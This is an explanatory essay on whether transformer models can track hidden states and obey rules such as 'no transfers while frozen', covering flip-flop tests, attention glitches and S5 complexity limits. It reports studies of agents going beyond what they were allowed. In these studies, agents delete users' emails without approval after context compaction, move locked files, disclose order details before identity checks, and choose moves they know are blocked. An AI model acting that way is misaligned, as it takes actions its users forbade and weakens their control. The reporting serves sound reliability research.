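# Can transformers reliably obey rules that apply only in certain hidden states?

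## What a state-dependent rule is and the ways a model can break it

A state-dependent rule is a rule that applies only while the situation is in certain states. For example, a bank clerk may move money out of an account except while the fraud team has frozen it. In chess, most moves are illegal while a player's king is under attack, and a chatbot must respond differently once a user has shown signs of crisis. In research on monitoring software, an older name for such rules is conditional norms. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) defines these as norms that come into force when a certain event happens, such as a driver entering Milan's limited-traffic area.

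Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now work under many such rules. They also work as agents, calling software tools to look up orders, issue refunds or delete files. A widely used customer-service benchmark requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a customer asks to return a camera and the agent discloses the order's details without checking who is asking. Without outside enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for conformance with such policies, and GPT-5 scored 83.7%.

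The architecture may cause some of these failures, since most of these models are transformers, which have known trouble tracking a state that keeps changing. But a model can also break a rule when the state is visible, and better tracking would not prevent those failures.

### The frozen account as a state machine

A state machine is a finite list of states plus a table showing which state each event leads to. The rule "after a freeze, make no transfers until an unfreeze" can be described by a state machine with two states, open and frozen, where the account starts open.

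| Current state | Freeze | Unfreeze | Balance check | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | go to frozen | stay open | stay open | allowed; stay open |
| Frozen | stay frozen | go to open | stay frozen | forbidden |

Suppose the account goes through five events: transfer, freeze, balance check, unfreeze, freeze. Its state after each event is open, frozen, frozen, open, frozen. If the customer now asks for a transfer, the agent must refuse. After one more unfreeze, the agent can allow the same request in the same words, so the request alone doesn't determine the right response. The state is hidden in the sense that the agent has to infer it from earlier events, which is called state tracking.

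How hard it is to track the state depends on how events are logged. "Freeze" and "unfreeze" each name the state they produce, so the agent needs only the latest one. If the log recorded only "freeze status changed", the agent would have to count every change since the last explicit record of the status.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) builds the same kind of machine for a rule that bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The machine has one state for before the first read and one for after. The second state has no transition for a send, so a monitor running the machine stops the program when it tries to send. Rules like this are safety properties, which require that no "bad thing" happens during any execution. Forbidding more actions therefore never breaks the rule. An agent that refuses every transfer would always comply but be useless, so a fair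 test has to include transfers that the rule allows.

### How a transformer reads a sequence

A transformer turns each token of text, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, weighting some more than others, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. The last layer's output is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Each run is called a pass.

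One way to track a hidden state is to keep a record of it and update the record after each event. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes this as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state s_t depends only on the old state and the latest input x_t. A recurrent model does this by carrying a fixed-size memory forward from token to token. A transformer can look back at the whole text, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If every state depends on the one before, each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last, and after enough updates the model runs out of layers. A recurrent model avoids this limit because its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

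A transformer need not fail on the frozen account, because its attention can go straight to the latest freeze or unfreeze without replaying the history. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that such shortcuts exist for every finite state machine, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Ordinary training found shortcuts in their experiments, but these were brittle and did poorly on sequence lengths that the model had not seen. Some machines also allow a shortcut of constant depth, and the section on shuffled cups uses complexity theory to discuss which ones.

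A model can also get around the one-way order of its layers by writing text before its answer, known as a chain of thought. If it writes down a state that it worked out in the top layers, it can read that state back in at the bottom layer on later passes.

### Five ways to break the rule

If the agent makes a transfer from a frozen account, at least five things could have gone wrong, and the record of its actions would look the same in each case.

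| What went wrong | In the account example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The text never gave the state | The freeze sits in a system that the model cannot see | Supply the missing fact |
| The model mistracked the state | The freeze is in the text, but the model treats the account as open | State the current state outright, next to the request |
| The model misapplied the rule | It has the account down as frozen and concludes that a transfer is fine | Probe the activations for the state and compare the model's verdict |
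| The action ignored both | Asked separately, it answers that the rule forbids the transfer, and it transfers anyway | Ask the model separately |
| The model lost the rule | A summary of the conversation has dropped it | Repeat the rule |

A probe is a small classifier trained to identify a fact, such as "frozen", from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

Office assistants often lack the facts they need to apply a rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is a planning document that only HR and managers may see, but neither its name nor anything else in the text marks it as restricted. Across 60 risky cases of this sort, each of five models broke policy in 54 to 59. Better state tracking would not have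 helped, because the models were never given the relevant facts. When Wu and Gong gave those facts to a separate checking program, it judged 93% of cases correctly, against 69% for a filter that saw only content. The missing facts are therefore enough to decide most cases, but this comparison doesn't show whether the models would have acted on them.

A good control for mistracking is to ask the same question with no updates. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people standing in a line, had pairs of them swap places, and asked whether one person was now to the left or right of another. The older GPT-3.5 answered 95% correctly before any swap but 54%, about chance, after a single one, so it understood the question but lost track of the positions. GPT-4o stayed at 96% or above through ten swaps. Newer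 models still make mistakes in less structured tasks. When Mozer and colleagues had Gemini 3 (Fast) think of a number and answer guesses, it contradicted itself, replying "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gives the most useful example, a small file system in which an agent must move unlocked log files into an archive and never touch a locked one. A background job occasionally flips a file's lock and announces which file it flipped, but not whether that file is now locked. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it wrote a chain of thought before each command, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

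Part of this failure is a tracking failure that written reasoning fixes. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether a file was locked and scored how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, the score was 0.99 for files whose last written status was still current, but 0.28 for files whose written status had been made wrong by later flips. The second score is worse than chance because the model relied on the outdated status.

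But the same experiments produced many violations that tracking can't explain. In the runs without reasoning, 106 of the 112 violations at log files involved a file whose last written status was "locked" and which nothing had flipped since, so the state was barely hidden. Mouseli and Moayedi also inserted an accurate table of every lock into a set of saved histories, right before the command. Violations fell from 49% of attempts to 32%, while the model's own reasoning brought them down to 6%. Giving the model the state therefore fixed some of the problem, and most of what remained must lie in the step from state to action. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model misapplied the rule or ignored it, because Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether a file was locked, not whether the agent was allowed to move it.

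*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates these failures in poker by having models write out four things before each bet: their estimated chance of winning, the chance needed to justify a call, the rule for choosing, and the decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the threshold at 16.7%, correctly restated that a gap of more than five points means raise, and then called because the hand had "marginal strength". Such misapplications made up about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. An inability to compare two numbers seems unlikely to be the cause, since 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications were in the cautious direction, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved them. Haiku's action differed from its stated decision only 0.7% of the time.

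Models do sometimes act against what they report, though. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b walk through a grid that it could see in full at every step, so it had no history to track. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These cases don't establish how often this happens.

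Both tests for knowledge inside the model need careful interpretation. A probe can show that a fact is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In the grid world, probes read the agent's location less accurately after it had reasoned than before, yet its actions had become more consistent with the state that the probes decoded. Asking the model separately may trigger a computation that it didn't run when it acted. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by taking activations from a run in which a file was locked and copying them into a run in which it was unlocked. The model's answer about the lock depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while its command depended much more on the earlier history. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can work out the state, but not whether it had done so when it acted.

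Finally, a model can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its input. When an agent session grows longer than the model can take in, the software replaces the history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the lost rule explains many of the violations but not all of them.

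### What "reliably" asks for

If a model breaks a rule with probability p at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An error rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one breach over 1,000 decisions. To reduce that chance to 1%, the error rate has to be about 0.001%.

The file-system figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. At 22.8% per attempt, a breach becomes more likely than not by the third attempt. At 1.4%, the best result with reasoning, that takes about 50 attempts. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for an agent that handles files all day. It also matters whether n counts attempts or prompts. The accurate lock table lowered violations per attempt, but the model then attempted so many more moves that total violations rose from 21 to 32 over the same 400 prompts.

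The formula is only a baseline because it assumes that errors are independent. Dependence between errors can push the true figure well above or below it, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability falls faster than task length alone would predict. It infers that errors within a run are positively correlated and concludes that long tasks do exponentially worse than the formula predicts. Correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because for a fixed average error rate, breaches that cluster in a few sessions leave more sessions clean. Long runs do worse than the formula predicts if the error rate rises during the run, and there is some evidence that it does. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

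Average scores hide these failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1%. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even a modest target takes a lot of testing to verify. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 3/n. The email agent's 100 sessions without a deletion are therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a breach.

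## Remembering the last setting of a switch

A rule such as "while the account is frozen, make no transfers" needs only one bit of memory, set by the latest freeze or unfreeze. Engineers call this a flip-flop, after the circuit that stores a bit in a computer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained thousands of small transformers to imitate one. The transformers occasionally returned the wrong bit, while a much smaller recurrent model never did.

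### The flip-flop test

A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instructions are write (w), read (r) and ignore (i). Every string starts with a write and ends with a read, and the bit after a read must equal the bit after the latest write. All other bits are random. For example, a model might have to complete this string:

w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?

The first write sets the memory to 1, the ignore leaves it unchanged, and the first read returns 1. The second write sets the memory to 0, and two more ignores leave it unchanged, so the answer is 0. Copying the most recent bit or picking the most common one would wrongly give 1. In the account example, the writes are freezes and unfreezes, the ignores are balance checks, and a read is a request for a transfer.

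Liu and colleagues trained models on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. They scored the models only on the bits after reads. They tested the models on new strings with the same mix and on two sets of strings of the same length with different mixes. Sparse strings had 98% ignores and only three or four writes each, so the right answer could lie hundreds of symbols back. Dense strings had 10% ignores and about 115 writes each. Both kinds could occur in training, but very rarely.

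The transformers had two to eight layers and up to 101 million parameters. On ordinary strings, they made no errors in about 26,500 reads, apart from a few runs in which training had not converged. On sparse and dense strings, they made errors at rates that varied widely between random starting points and even within the same training run. Liu and colleagues named these errors attention glitches. The recurrent model, an LSTM with one layer and 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth of the data and made no errors on any test set in any of 100 runs, so the training data contained enough to learn the task.

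Training on the rare cases, by adding sparse and dense strings to the training mix, reduced errors much more than any other change, and 6 of 25 runs had no detectable errors. The claim in the paper's conclusion that this remedy works "perfectly" is too strong, because the other 19 runs each made at least one error. Even a run with no detected errors only rules out error rates above roughly one in 100,000, because each of the two harder test sets contained about 350,000 reads.

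Other remedies helped less. More ordinary training data and longer training improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones, and larger networks did not reliably do better. Randomly blanking out half of the input numbers during training cut errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. A penalty for spreading attention over many tokens cut errors by a factor of about ten, but some of the resulting models put all their attention on the wrong write. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers and found no setting that reliably removed the errors without changing the training data.

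They also tested language models on an English version, in which Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the model has to complete "The light is turned". All five models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, got worse as the story grew longer. In an informal trial with the original symbols, GPT-4 answered correctly on strings of up to 400 symbols but failed at 1,000. These models are now obsolete, and current ones do well at keeping track of values that get overwritten, as the section on StateBench describes.

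### Why attention can miss the latest write

Attention is designed to fetch one item from a long text, so it's odd that transformers fail to remember a switch's last setting. They fail because the latest write looks much like every earlier write, and attention always gives some weight to every token.

Attention computes a score for each earlier token, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the right token has score s, and n competitors all have the lower score s − g. The weight on the right token is then

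e^s / (e^s + n·e^(s−g)) = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−g)).

With a gap of g = 8, the right token gets 99% of the weight against 30 competitors, 91% against 300, about half against 3,000, and 9% against 30,000. To keep the weight constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of competitors, n. But the network's parameters are fixed after training, which limits the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that if scores always lie between −σ and σ, the largest possible weight in a text of T tokens is 1/(1 + (T − 1)·e^(−2σ)), which is the same formula with the gap at its maximum of 2σ.

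A low weight doesn't by itself produce a wrong answer. Attention outputs a weighted sum of what the tokens carry. If the competitors are ignore tokens and the network has learned to make them carry nothing, the signal for the right bit is weaker, but later steps can scale it back up. Old writes are more likely to cause errors because they carry bits of their own. If all n competitors carry the opposite bit, the answer flips once n exceeds e^g, which is about 3,000 for a gap of 8. Dilution is therefore a plausible cause of the errors on dense strings, but a less convincing one on sparse strings, which contain very few writes.

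For sparse strings, distance is a better explanation. Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can do the whole task. The first layer marks the tokens that belong to a write. The second layer gives the token at position j the score c·(m + j/T), where m is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for others, T is the string's length, and c is a constant. Being part of a write adds c to a token's score, while coming one position later adds only c/T. For the latest write to get 99% of the weight in a 512-symbol string, even when writes are crowded together, c has to be about 2,400.

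If T stays fixed while the strings get longer, an ignore token more than T positions after the latest write scores higher than the write does. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a one-layer model, trained on 500-token sequences, on an 834-token sequence with two writes near the start. Early in the sequence, the model attended to the latest write, but by the end its attention had drifted to recent tokens that carried no information. They also proved that a one-layer model with this kind of position signal can stay correct at every length only if one particular product of learned weights is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve.

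### Later repeats and repairs

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) give much the same diagnosis in *TRA*. They argue that standard attention treats content and position as independent, so favouring one weakens the other. They repeated the flip-flop test on four-layer transformers with nine ways of handling attention and position. The results for four of the nine are below, given as the percentage of strings answered without any error, averaged over four random starts.

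| Position scheme | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.97 | 0.15 |
| Learned label for each position | 100 | 90.61 | 27.38 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 72.82 | 100 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern fits the diagnosis well. Without position information, the model can find a lone write at almost any distance, but it can't identify which of a hundred writes came last. Rotary encoding, which most recent language models use, has the opposite weakness. The scores on dense strings make errors look more frequent than they are, because one mistake among about 115 reads makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 1% per read would leave 27% of strings correct.

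Threshold relative attention, Opper and colleagues' own design, is the only one of the nine to get a perfect score on all three sets. It first discards every token whose content score is too low, then counts distance only among the remaining tokens. A write followed by 200 ignores can therefore still count as the nearest token.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) lets the tokens between two positions change how strongly one attends to the other, so a new write can weaken attention to older ones. In single-layer models, rotary encoding had error rates of 6.9% on ordinary strings, 40.3% on sparse strings and 0.01% on dense ones. PaTH had no errors on ordinary or dense strings and an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse ones. The rotary model's errors on ordinary strings suggest that one layer was too few for it, so this comparison probably exaggerates the problem for normal transformers.

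A more drastic fix is to stop using weighted averages. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) makes each lookup return only the most recent token whose key matches exactly, or nothing if there is no match. If every write has the same key, a lookup for that key returns only the latest write, so dilution can't occur. However, these models are weaker at language modelling. At the larger sizes tested, up to 834 million parameters, they only matched ordinary transformers about half their size.

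### Whether a transformer can hold a flip-flop at every length

The answer depends on how precisely the transformer stores its numbers. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied transformers with fixed-precision numbers and no position encoding. They proved that these models can track exactly the state machines that never return to a state after leaving it. These include a latch, which never changes back once set, but not a flip-flop.

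The limit arises because a model with a fixed number of layers can nest the question "did this happen earlier?" only to some fixed depth K, however long the input is. Li and Cotterell's proof can be applied to a switch that has gone on and off K times. Adding one more "on" to the history leaves the answers to the K nested questions unchanged, although the switch is now on instead of off.

Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. In the best run, the transformer was 100% correct on whether a certain symbol had ever appeared, which is a latch. It was at most 64.8% correct on whether the last symbol was a "b", where guessing gives about 50%. An LSTM was 100% correct on both. The second task would probably be trivial for a model that could attend directly to the previous position, but Li and Cotterell's models had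 no position encoding. Deployed models usually have one, so the 64.8% is weak evidence about them.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one layer can hold a flip-flop at every length if the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the length and attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens. If only the sums inside attention get the extra precision, the flip-flop is again impossible. Rounding also matters. The paper cites a proof that fixed-precision attention can handle somewhat more than latches if it adds floating-point numbers from left to right. Real transformers have fixed precision, so current theory gives no general guarantee for them. But they also have a maximum input length, and for any fixed length the two-layer construction works if the scores can be large enough. In practice, reliability therefore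 depends on whether training finds such a solution.

The best predictor of this so far is C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers stay correct on longer strings for any task that a C-RASP program can express. No C-RASP program can express the flip-flop, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives this as the reason for the attention glitches. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides, for any finite state machine, whether C-RASP can express it. By that test, C-RASP can express every latch-type machine.

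This is an incomplete explanation of the 2023 results. The theory is about strings longer than those used in training, but the sparse and dense strings were the same length as the training strings and differed only in their mix. The theory also doesn't specify how much training is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but reports a proof that no general procedure can compute the length bounds.

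Direct tests on longer sequences give partial support. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments. On values that could be overwritten, transformers without position encoding got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while those with rotary encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times that length. A recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, stayed correct up to 64,000 assignments. But the transformers also got worse on values that never changed, which C-RASP predicts they should handle, so the difficulty of the flip-flop can't fully explain their failures.

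Some evidence suggests that a related effect occurs in ordinary language models. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found that when Llama-3.2-1B was given random token sequences, its first-layer attention outputs varied less between sequences as the sequences got longer. Averaging over more tokens would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't show that the model forgets any particular setting.

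### What this means for "while the mode is on, do not do X"

To obey a rule of this form, a model needs exactly a flip-flop. The same need arises in automated planning, where each action in a plan can make some facts true and others false. To check whether a fact holds at some step, a model has to find the last action that changed it, which *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) shows is equivalent to the flip-flop task.

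Rules that can't be switched off again are easier to obey. If an agent must permanently stop contacting a customer who objects, every objection in the history gives the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one gets the most attention. Some reversible rules are easier too. If freezes and unfreezes strictly alternate, the account is frozen exactly when there have been more freezes than unfreezes, so a model can track the state by counting. A second freeze of an already frozen account breaks this shortcut, so a test of an agent should include such repeats. It should also include long sessions in which the mode was set once near the start, and busy ones in which it changed many times. The transformers of 2023 appeared to perform perfectly until they were tested on equivalent cases.

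Liu and colleagues hypothesized that attention glitches also cause some of the reasoning errors of real language models. But in the file-system experiment described earlier, most of the violations that occurred when the model did not write out its reasoning involved the kind of lock that it could report almost perfectly when asked. A glitch is therefore unlikely to have caused most of these violations, unless the lookup worked when the model answered questions and failed when it acted.

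## Following five shuffled cups

A flip-flop's state is easy to recover because each write cancels everything before it. But if five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time, the final order depends on every swap, so a model can't get the answer by finding the latest one. Mathematicians call this task the S5 word problem. S5 is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and a word problem is the task of finding the combined effect of a sequence of operations.

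The S5 problem is the main theoretical reason for thinking that transformers can't track a changing state. Under a widely believed assumption, no transformer can solve it for inputs of every length in a single pass, without writing intermediate text.

### Eight swaps by hand

Call the cups A to E and number the positions 1 to 5. Each swap exchanges the cups at two positions.

| Swap | Positions | Order afterwards |
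|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | D C E B A |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | D C E A B |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | D E C A B |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | B E C A D |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | B A C E D |

Cup A moves from position 1 to 3, 5, 4 and finally 2. To follow it, a person only has to remember one number from 1 to 5. The task is hard because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough. Leaving out any one swap also gives the wrong final order.

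### The impossibility argument

The argument compares a transformer with a circuit, which is a network of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input is. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, and their size may grow only polynomially with the input's length. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but whose gates take only two inputs each. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1, but some NC1 problems are probably not in TC0.

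Transformers with a fixed number of layers compute only TC0 functions. Within a layer, only attention combines information from the whole text, and it does so with weighted sums. Threshold circuits can add up a list of any length in constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the TC0 limit in 2023 for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

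The S5 problem is complete for NC1, so a constant-depth solution to it would give constant-depth solutions to every NC1 problem. David Barrington proved this in 1986 by turning logic gates into shuffles. Consider the list a, b, undo a, undo b, where shuffle a and its undo appear only if fact x is true, and shuffle b and its undo appear only if fact y is true. If either fact is false, the remaining entries cancel and the cups end up where they started. If both are true, and the order of a and b matters, some shuffle is left over. The four entries work as an AND gate. An extra shuffle at the end gives NOT, and replacing a and b with longer lists of the same kind feeds one gate into another. Each level makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

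This construction needs at least five cups, because the leftovers from one level have to work as shuffles at the next. With three cups, every leftover is a rotation, and the order of rotations doesn't matter, so the second level always cancels out. With four cups, the third level always cancels out. With five, the process can go on forever. Mathematicians call a set of shuffles solvable if some level always cancels out, as happens with three or four cups.

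Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that if a fixed transformer solved the S5 problem at every length in a single pass, the problem would be in TC0. All of NC1 would then be in TC0 too, making the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, in which case no such transformer exists.

### Four conditions

The argument assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is unproved. When Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. That may change. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes AI proofs from November 2026 that settled two other old questions in complexity theory, proving VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP) and finding the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. A proof that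 TC0 and NC1 differ would remove this condition but leave the other three.

The argument also assumes no limit on the number of swaps, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that handles every list of up to 1,000 swaps, or every list that fits into a model's context window. It is also a worst-case argument. It implies that any fixed transformer gets some long list wrong, but not how long that list is or how many others like it there are.

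The limit covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap.

### The same problem in chess and in state-space models

Merrill and colleagues showed that a chess game can encode the cup problem. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. A fixed sequence of twelve moves swaps two of these pieces, while a white piece steps between a1 and b1 to use up White's turns. If the notation gives only the start and end squares, you can't tell from "a8 to a7" whether a rook or a queen moved. To locate the rook, a model has to combine all the swaps.

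Whether a chess move from a8 to b7 is legal can also depend on the whole history of the game, because a queen on a8 may move diagonally but a rook may not. The proof shows that chess can be this hard in the worst case. That is weak evidence about ordinary play, because real games don't look like the worst case and standard notation may make the task easier by naming the piece.

Small changes of wording matter just as much outside chess. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, five people each hold a coin, only Carl's isn't a dime, and pairs of people trade coins. This task contains the S5 problem, but an earlier published test of the same general ability doesn't, because of how its changes are worded. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more shuffled objects in a video also contains the S5 problem.

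Carrying a memory forward doesn't automatically help. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba update their memory at every token by the rule

h_i = A_i·h_{i−1} + B_i·x_i,

where h is the memory, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. This looks sequential, but in S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, and in Mamba it is diagonal, so it only rescales each number in the memory separately. Threshold circuits can compute long products of such matrices in constant depth. Merrill and colleagues concluded that these models also stay within TC0 and have the same limit as transformers. Recurrent models with a less restricted update can solve the S5 problem with one layer, and the section on Olmo Hybrid looks at a language model that uses such layers.

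### Combining swaps in a tree

A transformer can track the cups with fewer layers than there are swaps. It can combine neighbouring swaps into larger shuffles, then combine those, without computing any cup's position until the end. This works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order.

To do this for the eight swaps above, we can write each shuffle as five digits. The first digit is the position that the cup at position 1 moves to, the second is the position that the cup at position 2 moves to, and so on. Swapping positions 1 and 3 is then 32145.

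| Round | Combined shuffles |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 52143. Swaps 3–4: 24315. Swaps 5–6: 13254. Swaps 7–8: 54321 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 54213. Swaps 5–8: 53412 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 21354 |

For example, swaps 1–2 leave the cup at position 2 where it is, and swaps 3–4 then send it to position 4, so the second digit for swaps 1–4 is 4. The final result, 21354, puts A at position 2, B at 1, C at 3, D at 5 and E at 4, which gives B A C E D, the same order as before.

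With n swaps, this takes about log₂(n) rounds, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. Even if each round took three layers, 60 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't rule out a deep model following far more state changes than most conversations contain.

Some machines, called solvable, have even shallower shortcuts, in which the number of layers depends on the machine but not on the length of the input. Liu and colleagues showed this using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks state machines into simpler parts. The parts of a solvable machine are counters that wrap around and memory units like the flip-flop, and each part can read the states of the parts before it. One layer is enough for a light switch that toggles, because the model only has to count the toggles and check whether the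 total is odd. Two layers are enough for a walker in a corridor who can't pass through the end walls.

Shuffling three cups also has such a shortcut. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) splits it into a switch that records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and a dial with three positions. Each rotation of the cups turns the dial in a direction that depends on the switch. This method also works for four cups and first fails at five.

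### What trained transformers do

To test whether training finds a shortcut, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 events. On every machine, including the one that tracks five shuffled objects, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. When the labels gave only the position of one of the five objects, the best transformer was 99.6% accurate, while an LSTM, the recurrent model from the flip-flop experiments, got everything right.

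Both results depended on a label after every event. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these labels, the transformers could fail to find a good solution to the five-object task, but the LSTM still learned it. Ordinary text rarely spells out the state after each event, so I expect training with few labels is more realistic.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models, mainly Pythia-160M, to predict the order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100, then looked inside the models to find out which method they use. They found two mechanisms. The associative mechanism is the tree described above. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l shuffles, so seven layers cover 100 shuffles. The parity-associative mechanism first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which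 rules out half of the possible orders, and then narrows down the rest with a tree.

Several kinds of evidence support this. Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then copied activations from the original run back into the first t positions at one layer. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, as expected for a tree. The accuracy of probes for the final order also rose roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, probes could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads focused on the odd shuffles. During training, these models learned parity before the exact order, while associative models learned both together.

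Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the shuffles one at a time. They caution that a model could match these patterns without using exactly the mechanism that predicts them. Even so, the tree helps explain how the models fail. Accuracy was perfect up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply, as expected when a sequence needs more rounds than a model has learned. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which mechanism a model learned.

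Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied what remains after the drop. They trained transformers with three or four layers on sequences of 100 shuffles. The models trained on five objects tracked the early part of the sequence exactly. After that, they gave the right order between 1.3% and 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.83%, or one in 120, by chance. They got the parity right between 79% and almost 100% of the time, and in those cases they gave the right order about 1.65% of the time. Knowing the parity leaves 60 orders, so a guess among them is right 1.67% of the time. The models therefore seem to have kept the parity and guessed the rest. Knowing the parity doesn't help with finding a particular cup, because cup A is at each position in exactly 12 of the 60 remaining orders, so a guess is right one time in five, the same as with no information.

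### Where the theory and the experiments disagree

Transformers mostly don't do much better on solvable tasks than on five cups, although they should if the boundary between TC0 and NC1 explained these failures. Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks with 60 operations each: the even shuffles of five objects, a solvable task in which order matters, and addition modulo 60, in which it doesn't. For both tasks in which order matters, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, even though the solvable one is in TC0.

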